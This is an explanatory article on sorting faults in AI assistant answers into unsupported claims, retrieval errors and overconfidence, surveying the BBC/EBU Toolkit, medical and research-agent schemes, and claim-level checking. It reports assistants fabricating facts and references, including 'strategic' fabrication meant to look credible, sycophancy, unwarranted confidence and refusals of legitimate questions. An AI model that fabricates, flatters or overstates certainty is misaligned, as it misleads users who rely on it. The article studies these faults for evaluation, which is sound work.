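# Classifying errors in AI assistant answers: unsupported claims, retrieval errors and overconfidence

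## How an assistant produces an answer and what counts as an error

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to generate new text. Users ask it questions and receive written answers, often with links to web pages. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summary that Google places above its search results. Some of their answers are false. Others are true, but the linked pages don't support them or the wording is more confident than the evidence justifies. Error classification means sorting these faults into defined categories so that developers, researchers and newsrooms can count them, trace their causes and decide how to fix them.

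Reviewers of factual answers deal mostly with three kinds of error. A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a reviewer can check on its own, and an unsupported claim is a factual claim that the evidence checked does not establish, though it may still be true. A retrieval error is a failure to search for, find, select or correctly use the documents an answer needs. Overconfident wording expresses more certainty than the available evidence warrants. To tell these errors apart, a reviewer needs to know roughly how an assistant produces an answer.

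### One question from start to finish

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, includes an example in which a user asks for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model's first output determines whether it searches or answers directly. Anthropic says Claude searches for information such as recent events, current prices and facts that may have changed, and directly answers questions about matters such as established facts. Shannon's birth date, in 1916, seems to be an established fact, but the model searches for it in the example. The distinction is evidently not strict, and developers can adjust it with standing instructions to the model.

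The assistant then writes a search query. For Shannon it is "claude shannon birth date", but a query may contain much that the user never typed. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The system adds the year and the code name. If the year is wrong, every later step uses the wrong material.

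The search engine then returns documents, in the Shannon case a single Wikipedia article. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error message, so the model may still write an answer without any documents to support it. In Anthropic's basic version, every result enters the context window, the text that the model can draw on while it writes. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs code that filters the results and passes on only what seems relevant. Filtering reduces the amount of text to process, but it can also remove the one sentence that mattered.

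The model then writes, "Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan". The system attaches a citation to this sentence, with the article's address, its title and an extract of about 150 characters. The extract gives Shannon's dates of birth and death but ends before any mention of a birthplace, so a reader can use it to confirm the date but not the town. To check the town, the reader has to open the full article, which may well say where he was born.

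Google describes much the same sequence for Gemini. Its system also returns a list of the queries and links each stretch of the answer, marked by its first and last character, to one or more web pages. A reviewer can use this record to see which page the system attached to which words, but the record does not show whether the page supports them. OpenAI warns its users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Assistants that search a company's files instead of the web work the same way. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

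### Answers from memory

A model can also answer from what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search separately, and also tests whether a model keeps to a document it is given. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% right from memory and 73.2% with a search tool. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% with search but 36.2% when it had to keep to a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, at keeping to a document (74.2% against 69.0%) but much lower with search (63.9% against 83.8%).

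The tests use different questions, and the team chose the memory questions for their difficulty, so the gaps do not measure how much search helps a given model. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. Still, the reversals suggest that a model does not have a single level of accuracy across tasks.

An assistant in a live product uses both what it learned in training and what it finds by searching. A model with an article in its context window still has everything it learned in training, so "Petoskey" could have come from either source. We can't tell which from the record of the exchange.

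### The source, the world and the evidence at hand

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this answer as an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might accept it because it is true.

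Liu and colleagues argue that every such verdict rests on choices that usually go unstated. There is a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true, and a view $V$, the part of that world the model can see. There is also a conflict policy $P$, which settles what happens when sources disagree. For a question $x$ and a claim $c$, a truth function then returns one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

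The answer about Holmes is false if $W$ is the passage and the policy is that the passage overrides everything else, but it is true if $W$ is the real world.

A reviewer can judge an answer by three standards. The first is faithfulness, or whether the answer agrees with its source, meaning the document that the assistant received or cites. The second is factuality, or whether the answer agrees with the facts of the world. The third is whether the evidence the assistant had when it answered, including results it never cited, justified the answer. Suppose a railway changes a train's departure time at noon, and five minutes later an assistant gives the old time because the railway's own page still shows it. The answer is faithful to the page and reasonable given the available evidence, but it is false.

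*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relays an argument that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while comparing an answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use does not. But outsiders often cannot get that evidence. When Oumi, an AI startup, examined Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and early 2026, it could collect the linked passages but not the text given to the model. It had to assume that the model received those passages along with the page titles and addresses, and it acknowledged that the real input might have included more.

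### Faithfulness, factuality and an older pair of terms

An answer can be factually correct without being faithful to the text the model was given, and the reverse is also possible. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. This answer is correct but unfaithful, while repeating 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two failures separately. Output that departs from its source is unfaithful even if it is correct, and a false claim is a factual error whatever the input was.

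The distinction draws heavily on research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries (four by machine, one by a journalist), and asked trained annotators to mark any text the article did not support. They sorted this text into intrinsic hallucinations, which rework material from the article into something it does not state, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material from elsewhere. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong, though that figure reflects the systems of 2020. The remaining extrinsic hallucinations were true, and the team considered such additions acceptable in a good summary.

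*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination their standard definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in the summary of an article that never mentions them.

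This slightly moved the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues had classed "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because it misused terms from the article, but they noted only that the article did not confirm it. Under the 2022 wording, that arguably makes it extrinsic. The meanings changed further once models began to answer questions without a source document. In the research that Ji and colleagues surveyed, a false answer of this sort counted as intrinsic because world knowledge was treated as the source. *The Map of Misbelief* classes it as extrinsic because the model has failed to draw on its training data. Anyone reading an evaluation that uses either term now has to check how it is defined there. The term "contradicted claim", for an unsupported claim that the evidence shows to be false, avoids this problem.

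### Three questions about one sentence

A reviewer needs to check separately whether the claim is supported, whether the assistant found the right documents and used them, and whether the wording fits the evidence, because the result of one check does not settle the others.

Whether an answer is correct is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports it. Oumi found that about 91% of the AI Overviews it assessed in early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. A single unsupported detail was enough to fail the "fully supported" test. Oumi also found that a third of individual claims were unsupported, while another analysis of the same product, reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026), put the share at one in nine. The same pattern appears outside web search. *EviDial*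 (2026) examined 42 cases in which all the models compared predicted the correct label for depression. The evidence for that label was sufficient in only 8 cases, partial or absent in 28, and contradictory to the label in 6.

An assistant can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald in 2026, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed answers, distinguishes between a misdirected search, a sound search that fails to retrieve the evidence, and a wrong conclusion from sufficient evidence. The Yo-Yo Ma error looks like a wrong conclusion, but it fits that category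 only if the text the model received included the list of inductees.

How certain an answer sounds can also vary independently of whether it is correct or supported. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge (a word such as "may" or "probably"), while 11.1% of their right answers contained one. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, that the way a claim is delivered does not reliably show whether it is supported. A claim's certainty can also change while the rest of the claim stays the same. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rephrased scientific and medical text, and up to 75% of the outputs altered the certainty of the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to strengthen it as to weaken it.

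A single sentence can combine an unsupported claim, a retrieval error and overconfidence. When Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI overview answered that there were "no credible reports" of his death. The claim was false, and a Daily Mail headline directly below contradicted it. Either the article never reached the model or the model failed to use it, and the answer gave no sign of uncertainty.

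Before scoring such cases, reviewers need a convention about certainty. Liu and colleagues hold that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. If certainty is part of the claim, an overconfident sentence is an unsupported claim. The table below instead classifies each sentence by its content first and its certainty second. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) takes the same approach by separating overstated claims from unverifiable ones. The table's examples concern an invented town library, designed by Ada Finch and opened in 1974.

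| What the search returned | What the assistant wrote | True? | Backed by the documents? | Right documents found and used? | Wording fits the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town archive: "opened in 1974" | "It may possibly have opened in 1974." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, too weak |
| The only surviving record: "probably opened in 1974" | "It opened in 1974." | Yes | Yes, as to the year | Yes | No, too strong |
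| A brochure with a misprint, "opened in 1964"; the search missed the archive | "It opened in 1964." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Town archive, with the date but no architect | "It opened in 1974. I think Ada Finch designed it, but the archive names no architect." | Yes | The date only | Yes, for the date | Yes |
| A page of opening hours | "I found no date. From memory, it may have been 1974." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
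| A page of opening hours | "It definitely opened in 1947." | No | No | No | No, too strong |

These families of error often occur together. A poor search leaves the model with little evidence, and a claim made without evidence or hedging is both unsupported and, almost by definition, overconfident.

Most of these errors are usually called "hallucinations", a term too coarse for a reviewer's purposes. Oumi applies it to any claim that the model's input does not support, even a true one. Liu and colleagues apply it to an answer only if at least one of its claims is false in the chosen reference world, so a claim of unknown status does not count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, but in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* they found that only 35% of the recent papers they audited defined it that way. Chaturvedi and colleagues found the definitions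 in the studies they examined so incompatible that they declined to calculate a combined frequency. Even with an agreed definition, an engineer told that an answer "hallucinated" would not know whether to check the query, the filter, the model's reading of the page or its choice of words.

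## The main classification schemes and how they differ

Several teams have tried to replace the word "hallucination" with lists of failure modes, which are specific, defined ways an answer can go wrong. One of the fullest lists for everyday assistants comes from journalism. In June and July 2025, reviewers at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The study involved professional journalists in 18 countries and 14 languages, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) web page *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Each broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and some added local questions. The reviewers found a significant problem in 45% of the answers.

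### The BBC/EBU Toolkit

Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), of the BBC and the EBU, sorted the reviewers' findings into a scheme called the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, published in October 2025. They start from four components of a good answer. It should be accurate in its facts and quotations. It should provide context, meaning the facts and viewpoints a user needs, and convey how certain each statement is. It should distinguish opinion, including any of the assistant's own, from fact. It should cite relevant sources for its key claims and describe them accurately.

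The 38 failure modes fall into seven groups. Direct quotes are part of accuracy, but they have their own group because misquoting someone can have legal consequences and readers expect a quotation to be exact. Editorialising, which also has its own group, covers opinions the assistant introduces in its own voice, which readers may wrongly attribute to a broadcaster cited in the answer. The last group, operational issues, lies outside the four components and covers an assistant's general behaviour.

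| Group | Component | Failure modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 8 | Inaccurate scope: seven bird flu cases "in the UK and Europe", when the figure was for the UK alone |
| Direct quotes | Accuracy | 4 | Altered quote: Justin Trudeau's "very stupid thing to do" became "stupid trade war". Wrong speaker: a minister's words attributed to President Zelensky |
| Context | Context | 3 | Omission of an important detail. Irrelevant response: a guide to restaurants in Kyiv, in reply to a question about East German voters |
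| Opinion and fact | Opinion and fact | 2 | Opinion without a signpost: the White House's account of its tariffs, given as fact |
| Editorialisation | Opinion and fact | 1 | The assistant's own slant: calling Donald Trump's tariff calculations "simplistic" |
| Sourcing | Sourcing | 14 | Invented link. Unsuitable type of source: a satirical website cited for a factual claim |
| Operational issues | None | 6 | Refusal to answer a legitimate question. Over-confident tone |

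Each failure mode has a definition and one or more of the reviewers' cases, often with their comments. Yezza and colleagues also drew on earlier research. Their list includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. However, the study did not focus on leading questions, and they call their examples of sycophancy suggestive. They do not explain how they turned the reviewers' comments into 38 categories, or report how often each failure mode occurred. A newsroom can therefore use the scheme to recognise a failure mode but not to judge how common it is.

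A reviewer may attach several failure modes to one answer, which helps engineers distinguish between cases of out-of-date information that have different causes. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. That answer also fits the label "lack of fidelity to sources". Copilot said that NATO had 30 members, which agreed with the 2023 article it cited but was no longer true. That answer also fits "out-of-date sources".

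The scheme handles certainty less well. Conveying the right level of certainty is part of the context component, but none of the three context failure modes covers it. The scheme instead lists over-confident tone last among the operational issues, alongside faults such as replying in the wrong language. Yezza and colleagues describe these issues as problems with assistants' general performance rather than with specific responses, yet both of their examples of over-confidence are sentences from single answers. In one, ChatGPT said in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". A newsroom that scored answers only on the four components could miss such a sentence. The list of failure modes also omits answers that hedge too much.

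### Schemes for other purposes

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) organises the research literature under two main branches, factuality and faithfulness. Some factuality errors, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, contradict known facts. Others cannot be verified, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness is broader here than agreement with a source, because it also covers following instructions and avoiding self-contradiction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, still uses the two branches.

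Medical schemes focus more on how an error could affect a patient. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of clinical error, including a wrong dose, a treatment that is unsafe for the particular patient, and under-triage, such as advising someone with chest pain to wait and see. The team compiled the list to test whether standard scoring methods would detect a single error of a known type that a model had inserted into an otherwise unchanged answer. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers per pair, and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

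Two further schemes deal with research agents, assistants that search repeatedly and then write a long report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the phone maker OPPO, uses about 1,000 reports to identify 14 failure modes, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. The most common, at 19% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning invented methods, data or cases that look scholarly. Failure to gather enough outside information came next, at 16%.

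Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, instead follow an agent's work as it plans, searches and summarises. They distinguish four kinds of error:

- Intent errors are faults of planning, as when an agent looking for full-time jobs ignores "full-time".
- Noise-induced errors occur when the agent finds relevant evidence and neglects it.
- Grounding errors are claims that the sources do not support.
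- Propagation errors are later steps that build on an earlier false or unsupported claim.

| Scheme | Categories | What the labels describe | Several labels? | Origin | Place of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit (news) | 38 in 7 groups | Mostly symptoms | Yes | Journalists' reviews and earlier research | Operational issues |
| Huang and colleagues (general research) | 7 in 2 branches | Symptoms, with causes listed separately | One per example | Earlier classifications | Among the causes, in a different sense |
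| Farrow and colleagues (medicine) | 13 | Symptoms | One planted error at a time | Medical literature, revised after clinicians' comments | A type of its own |
| OPPO team (long reports) | 14 in 3 groups | Symptoms and presumed causes | Several per report | About 1,000 reports | Part of "deficient analytical rigor" |
| Zhan and colleagues (research agents) | 4, with 6 measures | The stage at which the error arose | A separate score for each | A model of the research process and earlier work | No category |

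### Symptoms or causes

A reviewer needs only the answer, the pages it cites and some knowledge of the subject to label a symptom. This suits journalists and other outsiders, who rarely see how a product works inside. But one symptom can have several causes. For example, the Toolkit has one label for a claim that its cited page does not support, whether the answer cites the wrong page or the claim has no evidence behind it.

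Zhan and colleagues make that distinction by checking the other pages the agent retrieved. They call the error misattribution if one of those pages supports the claim and fabrication if none does. On 100 questions chosen to provoke errors, Salesforce's agent misattributed 21.4% of its claims and fabricated 10.6%. Grok's agent fabricated more (15.1%) than it misattributed (12.6%). Improving how the system matches pages to sentences is therefore a good first step for Salesforce's developers, but it would help Grok's agent less.

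This kind of diagnosis requires a record of the agent's work. Grok's website does not show its planning, so the team could not score Grok for intent or propagation errors. Even a complete record shows only the stage at which an error arose, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain what inside the model caused the error. Kim and colleagues look for clues to the cause by sorting wrong answers according to whether they persist when the prompt changes.

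Huang and colleagues list causes separately from their error categories, under training data, training methods and text generation. One cause is "over-confidence", by which they mean that a model gives too much weight to the words it has already written and too little to its source. The Toolkit uses the word to describe an answer's tone, but an answer that is over-confident in Huang and colleagues' sense could be full of hedges.

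Some labels that seem to describe only symptoms also imply a cause. Yezza and colleagues define fabricated facts as inaccurate statements that "appear" to come from the assistant and not from a cited source. "Appear" is suitably cautious, since the statement may come from a page the assistant read but did not cite. The OPPO team go further and define "strategic" fabrication as an attempt to create a false impression of credibility. A reviewer can see that a reference doesn't exist but not that the system invented it for a purpose, so "invented reference" would be a safer label.

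### One label or several

If every failure gets exactly one label, the shares add up to 100%, so the OPPO team can report that 28% of failures concerned reasoning, 33% retrieval and 39% generation. But an error may fit two definitions equally well. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model is given a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model writes "mountain ranges" in its summary. They class this as a conflict with the supplied text, but it is also a false statement about the world. A reviewer who had to choose one label would record only one of these two problems.

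Overlapping labels can record errors that occur together. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking clinical documents, can assign several error types to one sentence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, treats its seven categories as separate dimensions of an agent's behaviour. The disadvantage is that a single fault can appear in several rows of a table, so readers cannot add the rows to find out how many answers were wrong.

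The scores used by Zhan and colleagues cannot be added either, because they count different things. Their scores for grounding errors ($H_G$) and propagation errors ($H_P$) are:

$$H_G = \frac{\text{fabricated claims} + \text{misattributed claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$H_P = \frac{\text{planned steps built on earlier false or unsupported claims}}{\text{all planned steps}}$$

$H_G$ and $H_P$ can't be added, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of steps. An agent with $H_G = 0.2$ and $H_P = 0.01$ therefore doesn't have an overall error rate of 21%. The team average their four scores to select difficult test questions, but report six separate measures when comparing systems.

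### Theory or observation

A scheme built from theory can be short and orderly, and it can cover errors that nobody has yet encountered. For example, every claim fits one of the three values that Liu and colleagues use (true, false and unknown). But such a scheme can miss faults that do not lie in any single claim.

ChatGPT, for example, told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. This implies a share of about 11%, but according to the cited source, only 29 of the events had enough data for a judgement, and 25 is 86% of those. Both of ChatGPT's numbers come from the source, but it left out that only 29 events could be assessed. Huang and colleagues have no category for omission, but the Toolkit does, as do two medical schemes, one by Farrow and colleagues and one in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026).

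Classification schemes can also fail to record how certain an answer sounded. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, object that the usual research categories are based on comparing a text with a reference and ignore its effect on the reader. A hedged error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. This criticism applies to the factuality and faithfulness branches, but less to the news and medical schemes, which have a label for overconfidence. Farrow and colleagues, however, restrict theirs to unwarranted confidence about a diagnosis or a patient's prospects.

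Schemes built from observed failures are more likely to include such things, but they depend on the sample and on many small decisions. The OPPO team had five language models describe what went wrong in each case, starting from concepts taken from earlier work. They looked for pairs of concepts with a similarity score of at least 0.6, had a language model merge them where appropriate, and discarded rare ones, which left 51 concepts. They reduced these to 14 categories through three rounds of labelling and discussion with human experts. A different similarity threshold might well have produced a different number of categories.

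The team then examined 36 records from two other agents, found no new category and concluded that the list was complete enough. This is a fairly weak test, because a failure that occurs in one record in a hundred has about a 70% chance of being absent from a sample of 36 ($0.99^{36} \approx 0.70$). The result is better evidence that the list covers common failures than that it covers rare and perhaps serious ones.

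Farrow and colleagues combined the two approaches. They collected error types from studies of medical models and revised them after a panel of clinicians commented on their clinical relevance. They do not present the resulting list as exhaustive. It did not need to be, because they wanted a varied set of errors to plant rather than a category for every error they might find.

### Fine categories and their limits

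One objection to long lists is that their categories are arbitrary and do not carry over between fields. The differences between schemes even within medicine offer some support for this. Farrow and colleagues list 13 error types, *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists eight and *CuraView* lists seven. Farrow and colleagues treat a wrong dose as a separate category, while the LingSante scheme would probably count it as a "medical knowledge error", together with false statements about symptoms. *CuraView* orders its types by clinical risk and judges each sentence against the patient's own records. These differences reflect each team's aims, and a hospital could not simply add their results together.

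Schemes from different fields differ more widely. The Toolkit has four failure modes for direct quotes, which none of the 13 clinical types covers. The Toolkit has no category for under-triage or for failing to ask a patient for missing information. A general scheme avoids this problem by using broader terms. Huang and colleagues could classify both a wrong dose and a wrong date as factual contradictions, which allows comparison between a medical assistant and a news assistant but doesn't show that the wrong dose could be fatal.

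*Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, directly tests whether failure categories carry over from another benchmark. It used a language model to apply the borrowed categories to 17,409 failed steps by 25 systems. For ready-made research products, one category, "knowledge override", accounted for most failures. The name suggests that a model relied on prior knowledge instead of the evidence. Agents assembled from separate software components failed in more varied ways, and some of their failures fitted no category. The borrowed list was therefore useful but incomplete, even though both benchmarks concern the same kind of task.

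Long lists can also include categories that rarely apply. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses 45 failure patterns to assess agents that carry out research projects. Its 800 analyses produced 12,712 matches, or about 16 each, but one pattern matched only once and another three times, and all four matches were borderline. Reviewers still have to consider such categories for every answer they label.

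The usual reply to the objection is that coarse categories cannot guide repair. *Med-HEAL* (2026), for example, tested BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, on 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries and used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers into three overlapping categories. GPT-4o labelled 98.0% of them as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources, so at least 80% of the wrong answers had both of the first two labels. The label "factual error" gives an engineer almost no help in finding what to fix, and "incomplete reasoning" helps little.

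Being specific also helps reviewers notice errors. Farrow and colleagues gave graders pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing an error, with checklists for scoring them. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. On the hardest pairs, graders using the most detailed checklists reached 0.792. Without the items about specific medical facts, the figure fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A general instruction to assess completeness or relevance contributed little. The graders were language models, though, and people with medical training might depend less on the checklist.

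When the team added checklist items for known types of error, detection improved, but someone had to foresee those errors, and the new items also flagged some of the original answers. Even with a long list, a reviewer still has to be able to recognise errors that aren't on it. A scheme should therefore include an "other" category, and its owners should read the entries in it.

The objection is right about the fine categories but much weaker against the broad ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues started from published studies rather than news answers and identified five recurring types of hallucination: false statements, irrelevant answers, faulty logic, confusion about time and breaches of ethical norms. All five have close counterparts in the Toolkit. This broad agreement makes it reasonable to compare fields using broad groups while each field keeps its own detailed list.

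It is therefore most practical to record the fine label and report the broad group where a comparison requires it. An analyst can always combine "altered quote" and "wrong speaker" into "quotation errors", but cannot split a total of quotation errors without reading the answers again. The groups still need checking before anyone adds them up. A newsroom that used the Toolkit's groups unchanged would count over-confident answers together with refusals, so a fall in refusals could hide a rise in overconfidence. Moving overconfidence to the context group would solve this without relabelling any answers.

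## Identifying unsupported claims

Before a reviewer can label an error "inaccurate scope" or "fabricated fact", they have to find the faulty statement. This is hard because a single sentence often contains both true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into individual pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, only some of the information was supported. Most methods therefore divide an answer into claims and check each one separately.

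### Checking one sentence

In the earlier invented example, Ada Finch designed a town library that opened in 1974. When asked about the library, an assistant replies, "Designed by Ada Finch, this charming building opened in 1947 and was the first in the county to lend records."

The reviewer first splits the sentence into three factual claims, about the architect, the opening date and the records, and one opinion, that the building is charming.

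The next step is to make each claim understandable on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. "This building" becomes "the town library", and "the first in the county" becomes "the first library in the county". Missing context can produce a wrong verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a John Smith who, on a podcast about electric vehicles, expressed support for government regulations. The shortened claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false.

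Missing context doesn't always affect whether a claim can be checked. In a sentence about the split decision that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency, "the court" can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ask whether adding the missing context would change the fact-checking verdict. If a sentence is ambiguous and its context doesn't settle the meaning, as may happen with "They will update the policy next year", their extraction tool, Claimify, excludes it rather than picking an interpretation. In *DnDScore* (2024), adding context to claims after splitting them left their number unchanged but raised the measured factuality score by almost 13%. Some of those claims had probably failed only because it was unclear what they were about.

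The reviewer then removes anything that is not factual, including opinions, advice and hypotheticals. For example, the word "charming" is removed because no document could settle whether the library is charming. Claimify does this before splitting the text into claims, which avoids work on claims that nobody will check. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about the news, instead extracts every possible claim and filters the list afterwards. Each claim has to stand alone, be specific enough to check, make only one assertion and keep the meaning of the original answer. If the meaning changes, a checker could report errors that the assistant never made.

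The reviewer then gathers evidence. A reviewer testing faithfulness uses only the pages the assistant received or cited, while one testing factuality can search more widely. Here a wider search finds the town archive and a newspaper report on the library's opening. The evidence must be about the right subject. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a checker that confirms "Miller has been described as an architect" with a page about John Miller, a building architect, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies. The reviewer must also judge a claim by the information available at the time of the answer, so Wilde and colleagues give their fact-checkers the answer's date.

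Last comes the verdict on each claim.

| Words in the answer | Claim as checked | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Designed by Ada Finch" | Ada Finch designed the town library. | The newspaper names her as the architect. | Supported |
| "opened in 1947" | The town library opened in 1947. | The archive gives 1974. | Contradicted |
| "the first in the county to lend records" | The town library was the first library in the county to lend records. | The archive records such loans from 1976 but does not mention other libraries. | No evidence found |
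| "charming" | None (opinion) | None needed | None |

The second and third claims are both unsupported. An editor can correct the year at once, but has to research the claim about records further or remove it.

Schemes with only two verdicts differ in whether they count a claim without evidence as an error. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of long research reports, labels claims as supported, contradictory or inconclusive but combines the last two when scoring automatic checkers. In *NewsBench*, Wilde and colleagues mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise. The claim about records would therefore count as an error in *DeepFact* but not in *NewsBench*.

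### Kinds of unsupported claim

A verdict of "unsupported" does not describe what went wrong. Reviewers commonly separate seven subtypes, and the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* has cases of most of them:

- Invented fact: ChatGPT said that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up bird flu prevention zones in which keepers had to house their poultry. In fact such zones covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. The BBC article that ChatGPT cited did not contain the statement.
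- Distorted source: Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
- Wrong scope: The seven bird flu cases that ChatGPT reported for "the UK and Europe" were the UK's alone.
- Wrong cause: Copilot implied that Elon Musk resigned as an adviser to Donald Trump because of public reactions to an alleged Nazi salute. It offered no evidence of a link.
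- Wrong date or order: In June 2025 Copilot said that two stranded NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February". They were already back.
- Misattribution: Perplexity wrote that James II was the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave. Wikipedia, as Min and colleagues found, gives James II as the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, who lived centuries earlier.
- Faulty inference: Perplexity found nothing about the alleged salute on 1tv.ge, the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

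A reviewer can choose between these labels by finding the nearest true statement and checking how the claim differs from it. If changing the place would make the claim true, the scope was wrong, and if changing the name would, it is a misattribution. A reviewer who can find no such statement has some reason to call the claim invented. This takes research, because someone who had not seen the UK figure might well have thought the seven cases were invented.

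Some cases still fit two labels. Czech law neither permits nor forbids surrogacy, but Perplexity described it as banned. The Toolkit files this under scope, but it also resembles the faulty inference about 1tv.ge, because in both cases the assistant treated an absence as a "no". It can also be unclear whether the smallest distortions should count as errors. ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while its source suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE's reviewer considered the difference important, but another reviewer might have accepted "experience" as a fair paraphrase.

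When a source doesn't mention a claim, that is good evidence against the claim only if the source would be expected to mention it, as a cast list would but a broadcaster's website usually wouldn't. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. Min and colleagues counted this as a contradiction because Wikipedia would normally list such a credit. They examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that a single sentence in Wikipedia was enough to contradict each of 13 claims. For another 7, they had to read a whole page, often to find that an expected fact was missing.

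### Claim precision and the first automatic checkers

The verdicts on an answer's claims give its claim precision:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of claims checked. The sentence about the library has a precision of 1/3.

Min and colleagues built their measure, FActScore, on this ratio. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$, and a chosen knowledge source $C$, the score is:

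$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

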